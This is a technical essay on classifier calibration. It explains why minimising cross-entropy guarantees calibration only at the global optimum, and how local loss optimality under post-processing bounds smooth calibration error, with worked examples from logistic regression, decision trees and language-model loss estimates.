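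To test whether this limit explains the distance from the table, Izzo fitted logits to the frequencies for about 84,000 strings, with the limit as the only constraint. These logits came much closer to the table than any of the trained models. On this sample, the main cause of the distance must therefore lie elsewhere in the network or in its training, not in the bottleneck. The comparison favours the fitted logits, though, because they had to match only 84,000 strings, while the models made about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for a much larger set.

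### A minimum that does not exist

Training may have no minimum to reach, even when the model can express the right function. Suppose a blood test agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of patients. Let x be 1 for a positive test and −1 for a negative one, and let the model predict disease with probability σ(wx), where w is its only weight. The global optimum is w = 2.94, which gives a probability of disease of 0.95 after a positive test and 0.05 after a negative one.

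In a training sample of 20 patients, there is a 36% chance that the test agrees with every diagnosis. If it does, the training loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w rises.

| Weight w | Predicted probability | Training loss (nats) | Population loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

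Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, keeps raising w for as long as it runs. The slope of the loss shrinks like e^(−w), so w grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of 1, w is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The prediction for a patient with a positive test therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

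Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the same thing happens with any number of features if the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the features is positive for every example with one label and negative for every example with the other. Adding a small multiple of that sum's weights to any finite weights lowers the loss on every example, so the slope is never zero and the loss has no minimum. Over t steps of gradient descent, the weights grow like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. The direction of the weights does converge, to the one whose boundary leaves the widest margin between the two labels.

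Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a classifier with very large weights is almost a step function, with outputs close to 0 or 1. It is overconfident unless the labels are almost certain, and this is one source of the overconfidence researchers measure in real networks.

Training data is normally separable when a model has more parameters than training examples. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this case with noisy labels and normally distributed features in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They assumed that the true probabilities follow a logistic model, so the classifier can represent them. Even so, if gradient descent runs forever, the population loss grows without limit, and the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities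 stays above a fixed level. If it stops at the right moment, the predictions approach the true probabilities as the sample grows.

The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which no developer knows, so the proof shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the population loss came close to its optimum and then rose again while the training loss kept falling, so further optimisation made the probabilities worse.

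These results apply to models that are linear in their features. In deep networks, the loss can also have many local minima and flat regions, and Rahimi and colleagues note that even a local minimum is hard to find.

### How far language models are from the optimum

A language model's lowest possible population loss is the average entropy of the next token given the preceding text. Researchers call this the irreducible loss and estimate it by extrapolating from how the loss falls as models grow.

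Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this on web text from August 2026, which they chose to limit overlap with the models' training data. For a model with N billion parameters, their curve is

L(N) = E + A · N^(−η)

where E is the irreducible loss, and A and η differ between families of models. The rest is the reducible loss, called excess loss in the proof. For the public families, η lies between 0.19 and 0.31, so halving the reducible loss takes between 9 and 38 times as many parameters. On such a curve, no finite model reaches the floor.

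They estimated E at 0.317 nats per byte of text (range 0.260 to 0.334) by fitting five families together with one shared floor. The table compares this estimate with the measured losses of several large models whose weights are public.

| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Estimated reducible loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.061–0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.032–0.105 |
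| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.019–0.092 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.023 | 0.006–0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.016 | 0–0.074 |

The zero in the last row is there by construction. The fit alone allowed floors up to 0.352, but a floor can't be higher than a loss that some model has already reached, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped the range at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss. That loss is above the central estimate of the floor, but given the range, the model could already be at the floor. For the other models, the conclusion hardly depends on the fit. Qwen2.5-72B's loss is 0.061 higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on the same passages, so it must be at least about that far from the optimum.

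The same reasoning applies to the leading companies' own models. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss falls over time in both, and a model can't have been at the optimum if its successor has a lower loss on the same text. This comparison doesn't show how far the newest models are from the optimum.

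The value of the floor deserves less trust. The models behind the estimate have at most about 15 billion parameters, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) warns that such extrapolated limits are sensitive to the sample and the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, for example, one common formula puts the floor for code well above zero and another puts it near zero. The paper favours the second because most prefixes occur only once in the training data and so have only one continuation there. But this argument applies to the training loss, which a table that memorises the data can also bring to zero. The population loss also depends on the other ways the same prefix could have continued.

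If the floor is lower than Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate, the models are further from the optimum than the table suggests. Even at the central estimate, the theorem guarantees little. Qwen2.5-72B's tokens average about 4.8 bytes, so its reducible loss is about 0.37 nats per token. Pinsker's inequality also holds for many labels if total variation distance replaces |p − q|, and its bound of √(e/2) allows an average calibration error of up to 0.43. Yet Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could barely lower the loss of such models by readjusting their output probabilities, so a model may be close to calibrated without being close to the global optimum.

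## What the best model of a restricted class guarantees

Suppose training reaches the lowest population loss among the functions that the model can express. The theorem no longer applies, because P(y | x) may not be one of those functions. Part of the guarantee still holds, because the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter is zero at the minimum, and each of these equations restricts the errors y − f(x).

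### Logistic regression at its minimum

With two labels and logit z, the cross-entropy on a single case is ln(1 + e^z) − yz. Its derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − y, which is the prediction minus the label. In logistic regression the logit is a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Raising b by a small amount raises the logit by the same amount, and raising wⱼ raises it by xⱼ times as much. Setting the derivatives of the population loss to zero therefore gives one equation for the intercept and one for each feature:

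E[y − f(x)] = 0

E[(y − f(x)) · xⱼ] = 0 for every feature j

The loss is convex in the weights, so any weights that satisfy these equations also minimise it.

The intercept's equation makes the mean prediction equal the base rate, the overall frequency of label 1. If 12% of patients have a disease, the predictions average 12%. Actuaries call this the balance property and have long wanted it because an insurer's premiums must cover its claims. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) traces the requirement to Bailey and Simon's 1960 work.

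If xⱼ is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, only smokers count in the average in that feature's equation, so the mean prediction for smokers equals the frequency of the disease among them. By subtraction, the same holds for non-smokers. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, point out that this extends to features with several categories, such as region, if each category has its own yes-or-no feature. For a numerical feature such as age, the average age of the patients who have the disease equals the average age of all patients weighted by their predicted probabilities.

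These equations can all hold while every prediction is wrong. Take two yes-or-no risk factors whose four combinations are equally common.

| Risk factors | True probability | Best logistic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Second only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The predictions average 0.4, which is the base rate. They average 0.6 among people with the first risk factor and 0.2 among people without it, and both averages are correct. The same is true of the second factor. But people who receive a prediction of 0.35 have the disease 30% of the time, and the other two predictions are also off by 0.05. Having both factors raises the risk by more than the model can represent by adding their weights. Adding a feature for having both would correct all four predictions, because the model would then have four parameters for four inputs.

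The equations depend on the sigmoid as well as the loss. With squared error and a sigmoid, the derivative has an extra factor of f(x)(1 − f(x)), so the errors average to zero only when weighted by that factor, which is small for predictions near 0 or 1. The function that turns a prediction back into a weighted sum is called the link, and each loss in a large family has one "canonical" link for which the extra factor disappears. For cross-entropy with two labels, it is the inverse of the sigmoid. *The Balance Property* (2026) proves that models of this kind satisfy the balance property with the canonical link and generally don't with other links. A proper loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee even a correct average prediction.

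### Neural networks at a stationary point

The last layer of a neural network is a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. Call these features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on. At a stationary point, where the gradient of the population loss is zero, the equations for the last layer are the same as before, with hⱼ(x) in place of xⱼ:

E[y − f(x)] = 0 and E[(y − f(x)) · hⱼ(x)] = 0

This requires much less than the theorem does, since the point can be a poor local minimum or not a minimum at all. The equation for the base rate does require the last layer to have an intercept, usually called a bias. With more than two labels, each label has its own set of equations.

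Multiplying the equations by the last layer's weights and adding them up, along with the intercept's equation times b, gives a condition on the overall scale of the logits:

E[(y − f(x)) · z(x)] = 0

The left side also equals the negative derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1, where s is a factor multiplying every logit. The loss is convex in s, so no other value of s gives a lower loss.

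This condition rules out the common pattern of overconfidence at every level. In that pattern, label 1 occurs less often than predicted wherever z is positive and more often wherever z is negative. This makes (y − f(x)) · z(x) negative on average, which contradicts the condition. A network at a stationary point of the population loss can therefore be overconfident at some levels only if it is underconfident at others. However, developers minimise the training loss, so the condition holds only on the training data.

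*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It takes all texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplies their probabilities by a common factor, and rescales the whole distribution to sum to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to this factor is the difference between the total probability the model gives these texts and their actual share of the data. If the model can approximate this change, the difference should be small after training. This condition covers only one threshold, and the paper notes that it is weaker than a small ECE.

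Real networks may not satisfy even the equation for the base rate. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) replaced linear regressions with neural networks for predicting insurance claims. Unlike the regressions, the networks didn't exactly match the average claim in the training data. Their developers trained them with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and stopped when the loss on held-out data no longer improved. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) reports that networks trained this way generally lack this balance property. Early stopping can still be worthwhile, as the simulation by Wu and colleagues showed, but it ends training before the gradient reaches zero.

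### Why a finite list of conditions falls short

Calibration can also be written as a list of equations, but a much longer one. As Fissler and colleagues explain, a classifier is calibrated exactly when

E[(y − f(x)) · φ(f(x))] = 0 for every function φ

If φ is 1 when the prediction equals 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the equation holds exactly when label 1 occurs 80% of the time among cases with that prediction. To be calibrated, a classifier with a thousand different predictions must satisfy a thousand such equations, and one with a continuous range of predictions must satisfy infinitely many.

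Logistic regression reliably supplies only two of these conditions. The equation for the intercept corresponds to φ = 1, and the scale condition corresponds to the φ that turns a prediction back into its logit. The remaining equations concern the individual features, which usually can't be computed from the prediction. A neural network has an equation for every parameter, perhaps billions, but each one requires the errors to be uncorrelated with that parameter's effect on the logit, which usually isn't a function of the prediction either.

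In medicine, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels of calibration that closely fit this account. According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, each level implies the ones below it.

| Level | Requirement | Does the best logistic regression meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The mean prediction equals the base rate | Yes |
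| Weak | A new intercept and slope for the logit would bring no improvement | Yes |
| Moderate | Label 1 occurs with the predicted frequency at every prediction | Not in general |
| Strong | Every prediction equals P(y \| x) | Only if the model can express P(y \| x) |

In this reference, "calibration" means moderate calibration. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can have the ideal intercept and slope while its calibration curve is far from the diagonal.

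The difference between the mean and moderate levels of calibration matters to an insurer. Suppose half of its customers pay 300 and the other half 500, and each customer's expected cost is 400. Total premiums match total expected costs, but the customers who pay 500 subsidise the rest, and a competitor could attract them. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) calls calibration a minimal requirement for insurance pricing because it makes every group that pays the same price cover its own costs.

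Fissler and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in data on 82,017 workers' compensation claims. They predicted the cost of each claim with several models, including a Poisson regression, a relative of logistic regression with its own canonical link. On the training data, the Poisson model's mean prediction equalled the mean cost, both overall and for men and women separately. But its larger predictions still tended to be too high. Few claims had such large predictions, so they caution that estimation error may explain part of the pattern.

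### Logistic regression on two overlapping classes

Błasiok and colleagues construct a case with a single feature x and two equally common labels. When y = 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and when y = 1, it is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

Logistic regression predicts σ(wx + b). The problem is symmetric around zero, so the best intercept is b = 0, which leaves the equation for the feature:

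E[x · σ(wx)] = E[xy]

The right side is 0.5, because label 1 occurs half the time and x averages 1 when it does. The left side grows with w, from 0.426 at w = 1 to 0.547 at w = 2, and equals 0.5 at w ≈ 1.45.

| x | Prediction | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Just below 1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Just above 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1 |

The errors for negative x are the mirror image. Every value of x gets a different prediction, so errors at different inputs can't cancel, and the ECE is about 0.118. A reliability diagram with ten equal bins would show an observed frequency of 0.5 in all three bins between 0.5 and 0.8, 0.93 in the next bin, and 1 in the last.

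The equations still hold because the errors cancel. The predictions are too high for x between 0 and 1, which contributes −0.027 to E[(y − f(x)) · x], and too low for x between 1 and 3, which contributes +0.027. A steeper curve would fit better above 1 and worse below it, and the two effects balance at w = 1.45. The scale condition also holds because the logit is a multiple of x. This classifier therefore has the ideal intercept and slope that Van Calster and colleagues warn about.

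More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the whole population. The model can express a calibrated classifier. Setting w = 0 gives one, the constant prediction 0.5, but its loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.424 for the best slope and 0.347 for the global optimum.

The example is artificial, with sharp edges that few real datasets have. A gentler curve in the true logit would cause smaller errors of the same kind. Błasiok and colleagues also cite similar examples published by Kull and colleagues in 2017.

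### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is above 1, and gives the same prediction to all inputs that reach the same leaf. The prediction at each leaf can be chosen separately. By Gibbs' inequality, the expected loss in a leaf is lowest when the prediction equals the frequency of label 1 there, so the best tree is calibrated on the population. This holds even if two leaves have the same prediction, because they then also have the same frequency of label 1.

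This holds even when the tree's questions are poor. The coarse and constant predictors from the four-input example are both trees of this kind. On the overlapping classes, trees with poor questions also have a high loss but no calibration error.

| Predictor | Population loss (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Tree that splits at 0 | 0.562 | 0 |
| Tree that splits at 1 | 0.477 | 0 |
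| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | 0.118 |
| Tree that splits at −1 and 1 | 0.347 | 0 |

A tree with fixed questions is equivalent to a logistic regression with one yes-or-no feature for each leaf (apart from leaves where the frequency is 0 or 1, which would need an infinite weight). It therefore has one equation per leaf. Every function of the tree's prediction is constant within each leaf, so these equations together imply every equation that calibration requires. Błasiok and colleagues describe this as being able to relabel the leaves freely, and it is a special case of a more general condition on how a model's outputs can be changed.

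The argument is about leaf frequencies in the population. A deep tree may have only a few training examples in each leaf, which makes the frequencies it estimates as unreliable as those in a table with few examples per row.

The guarantee also no longer holds when a model averages several trees, as a random forest does. Averaging the coarse predictor with the constant one gives 0.65 for A and B and 0.35 for C and D, while the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2. Both predictors are calibrated, but their average is underconfident. A random forest in scikit-learn's user guide is underconfident in the same way, and its predictions rarely come close to 0 or 1.

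### What scikit-learn says about logistic regression

Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy on the overlapping classes but has an ECE of 0.118. This refutes the claim in the old scikit-learn guide that minimising cross-entropy is enough for calibration.

The current edition of the scikit-learn guide gives a different reason for its weaker claim that logistic regression is "more likely" to be calibrated. It says that the canonical link leads to the balance property when there is no penalty on large weights. For the overlapping classes, the link is canonical, there is no penalty, and the mean prediction is 0.5, exactly the base rate. The balance property therefore holds, but it concerns the average prediction and doesn't make the individual predictions match frequencies.

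The guide supports its claim with a plot in which logistic regression is closer to the diagonal than naive Bayes, a random forest and a support vector machine. It also notes that the data come from a linear mechanism, which makes the model "well specified". This explains logistic regression's good calibration much more than the link does. If the true logit is a weighted sum of the features, then logistic regression can express P(y | x) exactly. Bai and colleagues cite the classical result that the population loss is then lowest at the true weights. The best logistic regression is therefore the global optimum and the theorem applies, although fitting the weights to a finite sample adds error. In the example of the overlapping classes, by contrast, the true logit jumps from minus infinity to zero and then to infinity, which no weighted sum of x and a constant can match.

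A penalty changes the equations in a predictable way. If training adds (λ/2) · (w₁² + … + w_d²) to the loss, the equation for feature j becomes

E[(y − f(x)) · xⱼ] = λwⱼ

Multiplying by wⱼ and summing over j shows that the errors now correlate positively with the logit, so the predictions are on the whole too close to the base rate. The mean prediction stays correct as long as the penalty excludes the intercept. Debian's *test_common.py*, a copy of a scikit-learn test file, checks that predictions and labels have the same sum on the training data for a range of models, including several with penalties. It marks one model trained by stochastic gradient descent as an expected failure, with the reason "Insufficient precision."

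"More likely" is a comparison, so a single counterexample can't refute it. But the plot uses data from a linear mechanism, which gives logistic regression an advantage over the other models, so the plot is weak evidence about data whose mechanism is unknown.

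## A weaker condition that is enough: no gain from adjusting the outputs

Decision trees with poor questions can be calibrated because training can set the prediction in each leaf freely. The same idea works for any classifier. Suppose we replace every prediction f(x) of a trained classifier with κ(f(x)), where κ is a function of the prediction alone. If no κ lowers the population loss, the classifier is calibrated, however far it is from the global optimum.

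The overconfident predictor from the four-input example fails this test. Changing 0.95 to 0.8 and 0.05 to 0.2 turns it into the coarse predictor and lowers the cross-entropy by 0.140 nats, from 0.640 to 0.500. The coarse predictor passes because it gives A and B the same output, so any function of that output must also give them the same number, and 0.8 is already the best number for the pair.

### The exact result

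Błasiok and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For any strictly proper loss ℓ, a classifier with two labels is calibrated if and only if

E[ℓ(y, f(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, κ(f(x)))] for every function κ

To prove it, let c(v) be the frequency of label 1 among the cases with prediction v. Post-processing gives all these cases the same new prediction κ(v), so their expected loss is that of predicting κ(v) for an event with probability c(v). A strictly proper loss is lowest only at κ(v) = c(v). If the classifier is calibrated, c(v) = v, so leaving the predictions unchanged is best in every group. If it isn't, c(v) differs from v on a set of cases with positive probability, and choosing κ = c lowers the loss there without raising it anywhere else.

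This is the classical theorem with the prediction f(x) in place of the input x. Minimising over all functions of x gives P(y | x), and minimising over all functions of f(x) gives P(y | f(x)). Błasiok and colleagues know of no earlier statement of exactly this result, but they point to a closely related one that Foster and Vohra proved for squared error in 1998. In that version, κ changes only one predicted value, for example turning every 0.7 into 0.6.

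Rahimi and colleagues had already proved one direction in 2020, for neural networks with any number of labels. Suppose a function g maps the network's output vector to a new vector, which then goes through the softmax. If no other such function gives a lower population cross-entropy, the combined classifier is calibrated. This holds for any network, even one whose training stopped halfway. If the best g leaves the output unchanged, the network was already calibrated. Their proof applies the classical theorem to g, with the network's output as the input. It also uses the fact that small changes in the logits can move the softmax probabilities in any direction that keeps their sum at 1.

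### Three parts of the loss

The proof of the classical theorem split the population loss into the entropy of the labels and the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. The group frequency c(f(x)) splits the divergence again. For label 1,

p ln(p/f) = p ln(p/c) + p ln(c/f)

and label 0 has a matching equation. Both c and f are constant among cases with the same prediction, so averaging over such a group turns the p in the last term into c. The result is

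L(f) = E[H(p(x))] + E[KL(p(x), c(f(x)))] + E[KL(c(f(x)), f(x))]

The first part is the irreducible entropy. The second is the loss added when inputs with different true probabilities receive the same prediction, which discards information in x. The third is miscalibration, which is exactly the amount by which the best κ reduces the loss.

| Predictor | Entropy | Discarded information | Miscalibration | Population loss |
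|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.468 | 0 | 0 | 0.468 |
| Mixed | 0.468 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.492 |
| Coarse | 0.468 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 0.468 | 0.032 | 0.140 | 0.640 |
| Constant | 0.468 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.693 |

At the global optimum the second and third parts are both zero. Calibration requires only that the third is.

Statisticians usually combine the first two parts and call the sum refinement loss. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) credits this two-part version to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes calibration loss as the loss that optimal post-processing removes and refinement loss as the loss that remains. A worked example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) splits a log-loss of 1.12 in two ways, into 0.29 for calibration and 0.83 for refinement, and into 0.48 for the model's distance from the truth and 0.64 for irreducible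 loss. Together, the two splits give all three parts, with 0.64 from irreducible loss, 0.19 from discarded information and 0.29 from miscalibration.

The split also improves the earlier bound on ECE. That bound, √(e/2), used the whole excess loss e. Applying Pinsker's inequality to c and f instead of p and f gives

ECE(f) ≤ √(m/2)

where m is the miscalibration part alone. For the constant predictor, this lowers the bound from 0.336 to 0, which is its actual ECE. The new bound also avoids the main difficulty with the old one, that nobody knows the entropy of the labels. Since m is the difference between two losses of the same classifier, before and after post-processing, the entropy cancels.

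### Why the adjustments need a limit

The mixed predictor gives a different output for each input, so a function of the output can replace 0.95, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 with the true probabilities, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Logistic regression on the two overlapping classes also gives every x its own prediction, and there the best κ lowers the loss from 0.424 nats to the global optimum of 0.347.

A classifier that never gives two inputs the same output discards no information, so its whole excess loss counts as miscalibration. The weaker condition then holds only at the global optimum. This is a serious problem for neural networks, whose outputs are real numbers that rarely coincide for two different photographs. The κ that recovers the true probabilities might have to turn 0.7312 into 0.99 and 0.7313 into 0.2. No developer could estimate such a function from data, and there is no reason to expect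 a trained network to have learned it.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore limit the adjustments. Write κ(v) = v + η(v). They require η to change no faster than the prediction, so |η(u) − η(v)| ≤ |u − v|, and κ(v) to stay between 0 and 1. For squared error, the post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can save:

gap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − lowest value of E[(y − κ(f(x)))²]

A classifier whose gap is zero or close to zero is locally loss-optimal. This differs from having a zero gradient, because the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters. Logistic regression can have a zero gradient even when applying some function to its output would lower the loss.

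The gap and the smooth calibration error bound each other:

smCE(f)² ≤ gap(f) ≤ 2 · smCE(f)

Both halves of the proof start by expanding the square. An adjustment η saves

2 · E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))] − E[η(f(x))²]

The first expectation is at most smCE(f), because η satisfies the same constraints as the functions in the definition of smCE, and the second is never negative. Therefore no adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 2 · smCE(f).

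For the other half, let η be any function allowed in the definition of smCE, and let β = E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))] be its correlation with the errors. Adjusting the predictions by β · η, rather than η, lowers the expected squared loss by 2β² − β² · E[η(f(x))²], which is at least β² because |η| ≤ 1. Any adjusted prediction outside [0, 1] can be moved to the nearest endpoint, which brings it closer to the label. Choosing the η with the largest correlation makes β equal to smCE(f), so the gap is at least smCE(f)².

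Four examples show how the gap can lie near either end of its range.

| Predictor | smCE² | Gap | 2 · smCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.0046 | 0.0225 | 0.135 |
| Mixed | 0.0007 | 0.0063 | 0.053 |
| 0.55 for a fair coin | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.100 |
| Constant, nudged to 0.501 and 0.499 | 0.00000009 | 0.000597 | 0.000598 |

The coin reaches the lower bound exactly, and the nudged predictor almost reaches the upper one. Błasiok and colleagues use similar examples to prove that neither constant can be improved.

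The nudged predictor has an ECE of 0.299. An unlimited κ could reduce its squared loss by 0.089 by moving 0.501 to 0.8 and 0.499 to 0.2, but the limited κ can hardly separate two predictions that are only 0.002 apart. A small gap therefore guarantees that the classifier is close to a calibrated one, but not that its ECE is small. Here the calibrated classifier is the constant predictor, which is 0.001 away. Smooth calibration error measures this distance up to a constant factor.

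### Why cross-entropy needs logits

For cross-entropy, the upper bound fails if κ acts on the probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs. Label 1 has probability 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second, but the classifier predicts ε and 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the gap grows without limit, because the loss on a label with predicted probability ε is −ln ε. Changing the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 reduces the expected loss by 1.06 nats when ε is one in a million and by 1.75 nats when it is one in a billion.

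The solution is to adjust the logit z instead, by a function η(z) that changes no faster than z and is never larger than 4 in size. This also matches how networks work, since developers insert extra layers before the sigmoid and not after it. A version of smooth calibration error for logits goes with it:

smCE_z(f) = largest value of |E[(y − f(x)) · w(z(x))]|

Here w must stay between −1 and 1 and change by at most 1/4 per unit of logit. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

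2 · smCE_z(f)² ≤ gap_z(f) ≤ 4 · smCE_z(f)

As a function of the logit z, the loss ln(1 + e^z) − yz has slope f − y and curvature f(1 − f), which lies between 0 and 1/4. Changing the logit by δ therefore changes the loss by at least (f − y)δ and at most (f − y)δ + δ²/8. Let r be the correlation E[(y − f(x)) · w(z(x))]. Adding β · w(z) to the logit lowers the expected loss by at least βr − β²/8 and at most βr. Every allowed adjustment is 4 times some allowed w, so none lowers the expected loss by more than 4 · smCE_z(f). Choosing β = 4r lowers it by at least 4r² − 2r² = 2r².

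In the example with the tiny ε, an adjustment can now move each logit by at most 4. This saves about 0.4 nats on the first input, where label 1 occurs 10% of the time, and by symmetry the same amount on the second. The gap therefore stays near 0.4, which is 4 times the logit version's error of 0.1.

The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than the logit version, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. This leads to the most useful form of the result:

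smCE(f) ≤ √(gap_z(f)/2)

This bound looks like the one from the classical theorem, with the post-processing gap in place of the excess loss. A gap of 0.005 nats guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.05, even if the classifier's loss is one nat above the global optimum.

The logistic regression on two overlapping classes has the ideal intercept and slope, so no linear adjustment of its logit lowers the loss. However, a nonlinear adjustment that satisfies the limits lowers it from 0.424 to 0.382 nats. This adjustment sets every logit between −0.9 and 0.9 to zero and makes the logit grow at twice its original rate outside that range. The gap is therefore at least 0.042 nats, and the classifier isn't locally loss-optimal.

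### More than two labels

The exact result carries over to any number of labels, with the vector of frequencies in place of c(v) and Gibbs' inequality for vectors. Błasiok and colleagues expected the approximate version to carry over too, but proved it only for two labels. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, supply the general proof. They adjust the whole vector of logits by a vector function w of length at most 1, times a factor of at most 1/λ in size. If C is the largest correlation between the vector of errors and any w in the chosen family, then

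C²/2 ≤ λ · gap ≤ C

The number λ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues use 1/4 for cross-entropy, which is correct for a single logit but too small for a vector of logits. For example, predicting 0.55 for a fair coin gives errors of −0.05 and 0.05, so C² is 0.005. With λ = 1/4 the gap would have to be at least 0.010, but it cannot exceed the classifier's excess loss, which is 0.005. The correct value is 1/2, which gives C² ≤ gap ≤ 2C and changes only the constants in the argument.

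A harder problem is the size of the output space. Rahimi and colleagues argue that optimising over functions of the output is far easier than optimising over functions of the input, because the output has far fewer dimensions. That is plainly right with two labels, but ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000. Even if every probability had to be a multiple of 10%, there would be about 3 × 10²³ possible output vectors. Estimating label frequencies for each of them is as infeasible as estimating them for every possible input, because there are too many. Full calibration on ImageNet therefore seems to require an optimum that nobody can reach or check.

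Rahimi and colleagues' ImageNet experiments don't remove this worry. They added layers to ResNet-152 and trained only those layers, on data the network hadn't seen. With three added layers, which have 15 million weights, the calibration error of the top label fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Dividing all the logits by a single fitted number had the same effect. On DenseNet-161, the single number worked slightly better than any of the added layers, so the extra flexibility brought no visible benefit. The squared error over all 1,000 probabilities was also the same for both methods. But squared error mixes miscalibration with the other two parts of the loss, so it doesn't show whether the full vector is calibrated, which is what the theorem is about.

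Confidence calibration is a weaker requirement than full calibration because it concerns only the probability of the top label. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a classifier is confidence calibrated exactly when adding τ(c) to the top label's logit, and leaving the other logits alone, does not lower its cross-entropy for any bounded function τ. Here c is the top label's probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the top label's logit is c − 1 when the top label is right and c when it is wrong. If no τ lowers the loss, this derivative must average zero over the inputs with any given confidence c, so the top label is right on a fraction c of them. The converse holds because the loss is convex in the logits.

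Ordinary datasets are large enough to estimate a function of one number. With 10,000 held-out examples spread evenly over 20 levels of confidence, each level has 500, and the standard error of its accuracy is at most 0.022. Classwise calibration lies between the two extremes. It requires each label to occur with the predicted frequency among all cases where that label gets the same probability. By the same argument, it needs one function of one number for each label.

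With this reply, the argument still holds for large label sets, but confidence calibration allows errors on different labels to cancel, as they did in the ResNet-50 that Gupta and Ramdas examined. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, local loss optimality is a realistic reason to trust the average accuracy at a given confidence, but a much weaker reason to trust the probability assigned to the seventeenth most likely label.

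### When training should meet the condition

The argument so far applies to classifiers that have already been trained. Whether training produces a locally loss-optimal classifier is a separate question, and the proofs that address it cover only idealised forms of training.

One of these is structural risk minimisation, in which the developer minimises the loss plus a penalty on complexity. In the version that Błasiok and colleagues analyse, the loss is the population squared error and the penalty is λ · μ(f), where μ(f) could be the number of layers. They assume that applying any allowed κ to a model in the class gives another model in the class and raises μ by at most 1.

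Under these assumptions, the gap of the best model is at most λ. If some κ lowered the loss by more than λ, the adjusted model would be in the class and its penalty would be at most λ higher, so its total would be lower and the original wouldn't have been the best. The best model's smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ, which is 0.01 when λ = 0.0001.

Logistic regression violates the first assumption, because adjusting its output usually produces a function that no logistic regression on the same features can compute. A deep network can compute the adjusted output with another layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues argue that this is why depth matters for calibration, and they recommend model classes that can compute many such adjustments.

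They also analyse a procedure closer to what developers do. The developer trains the best model of a given size, then the best model with a few more layers, enough to compute any allowed κ. If the larger model reduces the squared error by no more than α, the developer stops and keeps the smaller one. Otherwise, the developer repeats the process from the larger model. The model kept has a gap of at most α, because if some κ reduced its squared error by more than α, the larger model would have done so too. The squared error starts at 1 or less and falls by more than α each time the developer continues, so the procedure ends within 1/α rounds. With α = 0.01, that means at most 100 rounds and a smooth calibration error of at most 0.1.

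The proof requires every training run to reach the lowest loss for its size, which real training doesn't do. But Błasiok and colleagues think something similar happens informally, because if one more layer would noticeably lower the test loss of a leading network, its developers would probably have added it.
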